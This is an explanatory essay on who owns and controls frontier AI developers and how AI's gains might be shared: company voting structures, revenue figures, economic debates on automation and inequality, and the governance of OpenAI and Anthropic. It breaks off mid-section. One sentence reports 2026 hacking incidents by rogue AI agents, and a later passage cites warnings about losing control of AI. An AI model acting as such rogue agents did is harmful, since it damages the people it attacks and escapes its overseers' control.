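# Corporate and international governance for sharing the benefits of aligned AI

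## Who owns powerful AI and what there is to share

Governing AI's benefits means designing institutions that determine who directs powerful AI systems, who receives the income from them and who has a say in how people use them. It draws on company law, taxation, public investment funds and agreements between countries.

Technical safety researchers try to build aligned AI, meaning an AI system that reliably does what the people directing it intend. This definition doesn't specify who directs the system, which is a question for governance. The operator, whose instructions the system follows, could be any person, company or government. Two equally well-aligned systems can do opposite things because they have different operators.

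Suppose one firm owns an AI system that does most office work better and more cheaply than people can. The system is perfectly obedient, so it never deceives the firm or exceeds its instructions. The firm tells it to underbid every competitor, and it does. The firm's shareholders collect the profits and the people who lost their contracts get nothing, even though the system has no fault for an engineer to find. This can happen without any malice from the owner. The same firm could have told the same system to design malaria drugs and sell them at cost. Whether an obedient system serves everyone therefore depends on who operates it and what rules the operator lives under.

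Developers have not yet made AI systems fully obedient. *Anthropic revenue jumps to US$16.8 billion in Q3 before IPO*, in The Straits Times, reports that a string of hacking incidents by rogue AI agents in 2026 brought public scrutiny on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. People who ask how to share the benefits of AI assume that this problem has been solved, or solved well enough.

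### Four things to share

Sharing AI's benefits can mean sharing money, access to AI systems, the means to build them (chips, data and skills), or a say in how they are used.

Money is the most familiar benefit of AI. It can reach people through dividends, a rise in the price of shares they own, or government spending funded by taxes.

Access means being able to use a system at a price one can afford. A developer can sell access through its own computers, which lets it raise the price or shut a customer out. Or it can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run themselves. Many Chinese developers have released open-weight models. As an example of the effect on prices, Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* reports that the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company had nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees toward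 cheaper models, including two Chinese ones.

The means to build powerful AI are much harder to hand over. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), citing the company's filing with the US securities regulator, reported that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Dozens of countries produce less than $100 billion of goods and services a year, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Matching Anthropic's 12-month bill would take most of such a country's annual output. The skills are scarce too, since Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

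A say can be a vote, a veto, a seat on a board or a law that binds the operator. It is the easiest of the four to leave out, since a person can have any of the others without it. Someone who uses a free chatbot has access but no influence over the company behind it. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does next, but it can't train the model's successor and has no claim on the developer's profits. A company or government that promises to share the benefits of AI may mean any of the four.

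### Votes and profits in a company

Companies own most powerful AI systems, so sharing their benefits depends largely on how a company works. A company divides its ownership into shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the profits and a vote, which is used mainly to elect the directors. The directors form a small board that appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders have little direct part in running the business between elections.

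A share in a company can carry two kinds of rights. Economic rights are the legal claim to the company's profits, dividends or sale value. Control rights are the legal power to appoint directors, vote, veto or change the company's rules. In a simple company, somebody with 10% of the shares receives 10% of the dividends and casts 10% of the votes. But a company can also issue one class of shares with many votes and another with few or none, or let an outside body appoint some of the directors.

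At Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, voting control is largely separate from financial ownership. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, The Tech Portal reported, while Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the initial public offering price. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the seven, had a fortune of about $22 billion just after the listing, less than a quarter of either stake, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). By contrast, the same article reports that Liang Wenfeng still controls 67.4% of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer he founded, so he has most of both the financial stake and the power.

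Rights to a developer's profits can be separate from control over the company, which can help or hurt someone who wants to spread the benefits. A government could own a fifth of a developer and collect a fifth of the dividends but have no influence over what the company's systems do. A charitable trust with no claim on the profits could appoint most of the board.

Owners who want something besides profit can also use a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A purpose that broad leaves the directors plenty of room in how they strike the balance, so it matters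 a great deal who elects them.

### Who holds the frontier at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest current capability. The leading ones are American, with several Chinese companies close behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI work almost entirely on AI, while Google, Meta and SpaceX build it inside much larger businesses, which makes their AI hard to value separately. Meta says its latest model, Muse Wonder, matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal questions. Meta was worth $1.6 trillion on 3 December 2026, according to figures in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Now Worth More Than Meta Platforms* (2026), but that includes Facebook and Instagram. Investors valued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, at about $1.77 trillion when it sold shares to the public in June.

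These owners overlap. Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops its own models and also owns part of Anthropic. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to Alphabet, Microsoft and four chip companies: AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC. Some of the firms that supply what is needed to build AI therefore also have a stake in their customer's earnings.

Anthropic's value depends on the share price and on which shares are counted. At the offering price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares that existed then, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares that people have a right to receive later. The price then fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. One percent of the existing shares was worth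 roughly $10 billion on the first date and $16 billion on the second.

OpenAI remains private. Its owners include a nonprofit foundation, investors and employees, and it has put off a public listing until 2027, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported. Its third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion exceeded its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

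A Bank of America analyst cited in Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* counts more than ten AI laboratories in China and expects some of them to disappear. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom and the internet company Tencent invested in DeepSeek's latest funding round, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. Tencent also backs Moonshot, as does Alibaba, which develops its own models. Investors raised their valuation of Moonshot by more than half between the summer and October, The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reported. But two listed companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and its rival MiniMax, had lost a combined $150 billion of market value from their peaks by October. Z.ai's share price on 1 December was about 87% below its high, based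 on prices from the German investor site AktienCheck's *Z.AI Aktie* (2026).

| Developer | Approximate value | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 trillion (3 December 2026) | $33.2 billion (January to September 2026) | CNA; Financial Express |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (funding round under way, November 2026) | $10 billion (July to September 2026) | The Straits Times |
| DeepSeek | $86 billion (November 2026) | no published figure | The Straits Times |
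| Moonshot | $50 billion (October 2026) | $1 billion a year at the October 2026 pace | The Straits Times |
| Z.ai | HK$185 billion, about $24 billion (1 December 2026) | HK$551 million, about $70 million (April to June 2026) | *Z.AI Aktie* |

The three Chinese companies in the table are together worth about a tenth as much as Anthropic, but the gap in model capability is much smaller. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, released in July, comes near the leading American systems on some measures. A scheme that collected money based on profits or market value would therefore raise almost all of it from American companies, while Chinese companies provide some of the world's cheapest access to AI.

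### How much money there is so far

Anthropic's revenue is small compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected $126.3 trillion for 2026, and Voronoi, using the IMF's October forecasts, puts it above $128 trillion. At the higher figure, the world produces about $96 trillion in nine months. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion over the same period is about 0.035% of that, or one dollar in every 2,900. This slightly overstates Anthropic's share, because revenue includes money that Anthropic passes on to its suppliers, while gross world product counts only the value added at each stage of production.

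People plan for something larger because AI revenue has grown so fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, according to the journalist Andrew Moran, and it was about thirteen times that in the same months of 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was roughly $68 billion. To reach 1% of gross world product, that would have to grow about nineteenfold, which would take just under two years if it kept growing at that quarter's rate of 47% a quarter. That pace may not last. Growth had already slowed from above 140% the quarter before, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was unchanged from two months earlier.

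A company can also have large revenue but no profit to share. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had made a profit in the third quarter "on an adjusted basis". Its filing for the same quarter showed an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.29 billion. The net loss was mainly due to an accounting charge on its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). A promise to give away a tenth of "profits" would have paid out something if profit meant the adjusted figure, but nothing under either of the other two measures.

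The large gains so far are in share value. Investors have valued Anthropic at $1.6 trillion because they expect large profits later, and that has made its existing shareholders rich. People with a claim only on the profits are still waiting for them.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone designing institutions to share the benefits of AI first has to decide whether they are needed. If competition and falling prices would spread the gains by themselves, most of the remaining work is unnecessary. If they wouldn't, the designer has to settle who controls AI before deciding how to share the money, because a board that answers only to investors may be able to undo an earlier board's promises. That means working out how to make a public purpose binding inside an AI company, and whether the law should limit who may direct the most capable systems, regardless of what their owners want.

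To share the financial gains, a company can commit part of its profits or stock in advance, before anyone knows who will make those gains, or a government can collect a public share through taxes or by owning part of the company. Either way, somebody has to decide who receives the money and who controls the fund that holds it, preferably before the fund contains money that people could fight over.

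All of this could happen inside one country, but most people live outside the two countries where the leading developers are based. Governments and companies in those two countries have to choose what to offer everyone else: payments, access, or help building their own AI. An offer can outlast the government or chief executive who made it only if an international body holds the country or company to it and the body's members want to stay in.

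## Checking whether the gains would spread by themselves

The case for governing AI's gains even after engineers have solved alignment rests on four premises:

1. An aligned AI system does what its operator wants.
2. Only a few people, companies and governments will operate the most capable systems.
3. AI can replace human labor, which gives most people both their income and their bargaining power.
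4. Elections, public schools, welfare programs and similar institutions serve ordinary people partly because governments and employers need their labor.

If all four premises hold, most people could end up poor or without influence even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. Nobody has to intend this outcome, unlike when a group uses AI to seize power. But each premise has critics, and anyone who rejects one has much less reason to build new institutions.

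### Aligning a system with everyone

A developer could in principle make the first premise false by building a system that serves humanity as a whole instead of a particular operator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described one version in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act where those wishes agree. If it worked, it could decide how wealth is distributed, and boards and tax offices would have little left to decide.

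It's hard to see who would release such a system. Customers pay for AI that follows their instructions, and a firm that buys an agent to negotiate with its suppliers doesn't want one that gives the suppliers' interests equal weight. The people with control rights over a developer would have to give up revenue and power to release it, so whether they did would depend heavily on who they were.

The designers would also have to combine wishes that conflict. Suppose a third of people want the gains spent on cash payments first, public services second and medical research last. Another third rank services first, research second and payments last. The remaining third rank research first, payments second and services last. Two thirds of people prefer payments to services, two thirds prefer services to research, and two thirds prefer research to payments. No option beats both of the others, so the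 designers' tie-breaking rule decides where the money goes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of mild conditions on fairness and consistency. Yudkowsky's system would act only where people's wishes agree, but people may never agree on how to divide money. If the system divided it anyway, it would apply a distribution policy written by a handful of engineers, unless somebody else had a say.

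### Competition and falling prices

Even if only a few companies operate the best systems, competition between them could pass most of the gains to their customers. The best-known evidence for this is the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total social gain from innovation in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers.

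Nordhaus built a model in which new technology lowers the cost of production. He used economy-wide figures, rather than the profits from individual inventions, to estimate how much of the saving firms kept as extra profit. He put that share at about 7% when an innovation is new, and judged that the extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. On these estimates, if an invention saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh, while the invention continues to save $100 a year.

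Users of AI have been doing rather well so far. Cheaper models have let customers such as Coinbase cut their spending, and because OpenAI was losing money, its investors covered more than half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026.

A small share of a huge gain is still a lot of money, though. If AI added $50 trillion a year to world output, which is less than half of today's total, 2.2% of that would be $1.1 trillion a year for the owners of a few companies.

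A bigger problem with relying on Nordhaus's estimate is that it comes from a period when most consumers had jobs. Labor's share of US national income stayed at around 60% for over a century, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*, so most households had wages to spend when prices fell. A household with no income gains much less, because it still can't pay rent even if services such as legal advice become free. Nordhaus's figure is therefore good evidence that AI companies won't keep everything, but weak evidence about what happens to people whose labor nobody wants to buy.

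### Whether machines can replace most labor

Much of the recent debate on this point responds to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), which argues that full automation would make inequality extreme. The paper starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital, meaning everything productive besides labor, used to need workers. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose.

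The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms swap labor for capital when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In the standard textbook model, the ratio of capital's total income to labor's is proportional to (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income therefore rises if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose capital starts with 40% of all income and capital per worker then quadruples. Capital's share falls to 14% if σ is 0.5 and rises to 57% if σ is 2.

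Most past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1, according to Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution*, which reports a critique of Piketty by the economist Matthew Rognlie. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that also suggests a value below 1 for the United States. They claim that sufficiently advanced AI and robotics will push the elasticity above 1. Once machines can do every task, additional machines stay useful without additional workers, and the share of income going to the machines' owners rises toward 100%.

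Trammell and Patel work out what this would do to inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But poorer Americans' wealth is largely in their homes, which gain little from automation, while the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore think the figure for income could reach 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They expect the gap to keep growing from there, because the rich save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that ordinary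 savers can't.

In a footnote citing Nordhaus, they observe that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that complement it, so they don't assume that the AI developers will be the main winners. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and make their plentiful labor more productive.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but disputes that labor's share will approach zero. That would require either that machines substitute perfectly for people in everything or that capital keep growing faster than labor forever. Investors will fund that growth only while each new machine earns enough to cover the value it loses and reward them for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because older machines become obsolete sooner. If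 AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% annual return for waiting, each new machine must return more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops and capital's share settles below 100%, perhaps at 70%.

Albrecht also disputes the remedy, a steep worldwide tax on capital. If savers can't get the return they require after tax, they build fewer machines, and workers who still depend on those machines earn less. Owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume their wealth instead of investing it. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth and still think it worthwhile.

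A different objection is that people will always want some things from other people. Trammell took this up in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, but prices depend on what one more good is worth to the buyer. If L stays at 1 while K grows, labor's share of all spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

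Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero eventually. Other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches and any good, such as weapons, whose value lies in having more than a rival. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people give up more by spending an evening at a concert if machines can offer a far better way to spend it. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of US output, so they would have to grow a great deal to sustain labor's share.

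Governance matters well before labor's share gets near zero. A fall from 60% to 30%, which Albrecht's model allows, would shift 30% of national income from workers to owners. Workers might still be better off, since their total pay would rise by half if the economy tripled in size. Trammell also thinks wages could rise in absolute terms while labor's share shrinks. The premise about income is therefore weaker than the premise about bargaining power, because people could earn more and still matter less to the people who run the economy.

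### What the job figures show

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report on missing office jobs by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the jobs were missing because employers weren't hiring, rather than because of layoffs.

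In April 2025, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicted that large firms would respond to AI first by hiring fewer junior staff, and only later, perhaps in a recession, by dismissing more senior staff. Recent job postings match this prediction. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

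That is a small effect. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of an industry's postings, a 5% drop would take them to 19%. The headline shortfall of 1.5 million is measured against an extrapolated trend, so it depends on the years used to calculate that trend. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic may explain part of the gap, and a firm that hired too many people in 2021 can shrink by not replacing those who leave. AI is also a poor explanation for the start of the decline, because in April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was a month old, and few firms can have replaced anyone with it. AI could be behind the later part of the decline.

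Forecasts don't establish whether the gains would spread by themselves either. The consultancy McKinsey expects the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers may need to change occupation, with a range from 6 million to 16 million depending largely on how fast firms adopt automation. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. New kinds of work may also be hard to see because standard labor statistics are poor at capturing jobs that emerge from new technologies, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*.

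So far, the figures are consistent with AI beginning to replace junior office workers in one country. They don't show a collapse in the demand for labor, and the evidence is far too weak to conclude that the replacement premise has already come true.

Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to act early. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he argues for keeping everyone employed instead of relying on cash payments, and for using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, teaching and public services. He reasons that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions because they are able to leave, while a monthly payment replaces only the income from a job.

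### Why governments look after people who work

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on this kind of leverage. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason they give is that neither can function without human work, so both have to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. This second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without human work.

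The process they fear starts when a company replaces staff with AI because its competitors will undercut it otherwise. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what households want. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to represent citizens whose work no longer funds it. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them automate further. In a milder version, people live comfortably but lose their influence over the economy. In a harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

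This can all happen even if every AI system serves its owner faithfully and every owner makes sensible decisions, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by asking why powerful organizations invest in ordinary people. They answer that people produce taxes and profits, and that people can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labor removes the first of these reasons. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one of their chapters, stresses that the main worry is this loss of incentive, more than inequality between people.

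One source of evidence on whether the gains would spread by themselves is countries that depend on natural resources. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Political scientists call this pattern the resource curse. A government that gets its revenue from natural resources has little financial reason to build schools.

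But resource money doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly above $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they think their survival depends on it. Norway, which Drago and Laine treat as the best case, was an established democracy with a working tax system before it struck oil in 1969. The analogy is therefore a reason both for concern and for setting up institutions early, since Norway's voters already had power over the government when the money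 arrived.

The argument has other weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give voters time to react. Trammell and Patel also doubt that people must be economically useful to keep democracy. They argue that power can also come from the ability to cause harm, and that a society could deliberately preserve enough of that ability for citizens to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. Kulveit has answered that people's share of any useful capacity for violence would fall along with their economic role. Threats of sabotage would in any case be an odd foundation for a welfare state, and votes, courts and ownership look like better things to preserve.

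Existing taxes might still be enough. Trammell and Patel observe that a democracy should find redistribution easier after full automation, because it would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. The blogger thezvi argues in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich world, provided that humans stay in control and can enforce it. If AI multiplied today's gross world product of about $128 trillion by ten, 1% of the new total would be roughly $1,500 a year for every person alive, above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

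Owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move, so countries would have to agree on a tax on capital or compete to lower it. Governments also tax on behalf of their own voters. Congress could collect 1% of Anthropic's profits, but a farmer in Malawi can't vote in US elections. Existing tax systems could plausibly share the gains with Americans, if American voters keep their influence, but they include almost no provision for sharing them with everybody else.

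### What "distributed well" could mean

People can agree that the gains need governing and still disagree about the goal. The table shows two ways of dividing income in an imaginary country with three equal groups.

| Annual income per person | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | $16,000 | $16,000 | $100,000 | $44,000 |
| Distribution B | $14,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $38,000 |

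Somebody who cares about a floor wants everyone to have enough and doesn't mind what happens above that. If a decent life costs $15,000, they would prefer A, because a third of the country falls short in B. An egalitarian, who cares about the gaps between people, would prefer B because its Gini coefficient is 0.27, compared with 0.42 for A.

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished equality from priority to the worst off, the view that a gain matters more the poorer the person who receives it, whether or not it narrows a gap. This view is commonly applied by counting every doubling of income as equally good, so an extra dollar for someone on $16,000 counts about six times as much as one for someone on $100,000. By this measure B is better, because the middle third's income more than doubles, which outweighs the other two groups' losses. Under a stricter version, close to the philosopher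 John Rawls's difference principle, only the poorest group's income counts, so A is better.

Someone who judges by fair procedure can't choose between A and B from the table, because the choice depends on how the country arrived at each one. If citizens voted for A in a free election and one company's chief executive imposed B, that person would prefer A even if B looked better on every other measure.

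People in the debate over automation disagree about which of these standards to use. Patel considers extreme inequality a problem even in a world where everyone is rich. thezvi would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now, but concedes that enough wealth soon turns into power. That gives even someone who only wants a secure floor a reason to care how much the richest have. In A, the richest third receive about three quarters of all income, and they may use it to persuade a later government to lower the floor.

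In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle as a standard that people with different views could share. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He argues, in part, that it is only fair for everyone to get a share of the gains because everyone on Earth bears the risk of such a project.

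The principle rules out leaving anyone with nothing, but it doesn't specify how much each person should get or what to compare it with. If everyone in the imaginary country had $12,000 before AI, both distributions benefit all. If the poorest third had $15,000, B makes them worse off, so it doesn't meet the principle. A developer could satisfy the wording by raising the poorest third's income by a dollar a year. Anthropic's stated purpose leaves the same questions open.

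## Giving a public purpose power over the company's board

A purpose as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity" changes what a company does only if somebody can hold its directors to it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. OpenAI has also given a nonprofit foundation the power to choose directors, and Anthropic has given that power to a trust. Whether either body could stop a decision that was profitable but bad for the public depends on the voting rules and on who would support that body in a dispute.

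### What directors must do by law

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people affected, but it does not set the weight of each. A board can therefore comply whether it nearly always puts profit first or nearly always puts the public first.

Courts give directors wide discretion. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a developer's safety staff ask for another month to test a new model, and the directors read and discuss the request but release the model at once because a rival is about to launch. A court would very probably accept that decision, because plenty of sensible businesspeople would do the same. It would probably also accept a delay that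 cost shareholders billions. The law therefore protects directors who want to put the public ahead of profit, but doesn't require anyone to do so. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance, and a company can excuse its directors from paying damages if they strike it badly.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only $2 million of shares when that is less than 2%. OpenAI is private, so plaintiffs would need about $25 billion of its stock at the valuation in its latest funding round. Anthropic's listing cut its threshold from tens of billions of dollars to $2 million, or about 16,400 shares at the record price of 3 December 2026.

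The people whom the company is supposed to benefit can't sue, because directors owe them no duty on that account. Without this rule, a company meant to benefit humanity could face claims from roughly eight billion people. A campaign group could try to get round the rule by buying $2 million of Anthropic shares, but Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned their shares at the time of the decision they object to. The group would also have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could have approved that decision.

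A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years. It does not have to publish the report unless its own rules require it, so outsiders may not learn what the directors did.

### How OpenAI's Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation took a 26% economic stake, but it controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N.

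As long as the Foundation holds Class N shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or, with narrow exceptions, give other shares a vote on directors. These terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

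The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* says. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, explains that shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of seven, the limit is two directors a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favor. Microsoft held roughly 27% after the restructuring, so no dismissal could have passed without the support of at least one of Microsoft and the Foundation.

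The Foundation could weaken that defense by selling its ordinary shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it would still control the board, because Class N is separate from the economic stake. Bracy, whose coalition campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, considers this a risk that investors should be told about. For anyone who cares more about the mission than the share price, it is one of the design's better features. The Foundation's directors can also choose to give up Class N, so its control lasts only as long as they want to keep it.

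On safety, OpenAI's rules go well beyond the Delaware statute. When the company's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. In the example of the extra month of testing, they couldn't refuse because of lost sales. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board.

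Much depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain objects that the committee's powers rest partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published. The coalition also regrets that the mission doesn't explicitly come first in other areas where profit might conflict with it, such as lobbying.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards consist largely of the same people. Seven of the eight Foundation directors at the time of the restructuring also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. If the company neglected its mission, the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss a board made up mostly of themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that they largely defer to Altman. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and directors who sit on both boards do at least know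 what the company is doing. The memorandum requires these directors to have annual training on their separate duties, but that seems a small remedy for a conflict this size.

The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to have one more of its existing Foundation directors serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, the Foundation added an outsider, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Few companies appoint a director who says that in public. He joined the safety committee, where his expertise should help, though one member can't ordinarily outvote the rest. His appointment doesn't clearly meet the memorandum's requirement, which refers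 to a director who was already serving in October 2025.

### How Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders

In 2023 Anthropic, which had no existing nonprofit to put in charge, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with seats for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on most other matters.

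Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the Trust's lawyers, describes a plan for the Trust to choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The lawyers set it up as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. This means nobody has quite as strong an interest in taking a lazy trustee to court as the beneficiaries of an ordinary family trust do.

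NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, because its authority works only through the board. The trustees would need the directors they elected to vote him out, or to replace those directors with people who would.

Class F is the single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The co-founders hold the share through a company, Founder LLC. A majority of the seven decides how to cast its vote, so four people can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If no majority agrees, the share's vote splits in the same proportions as the public's.

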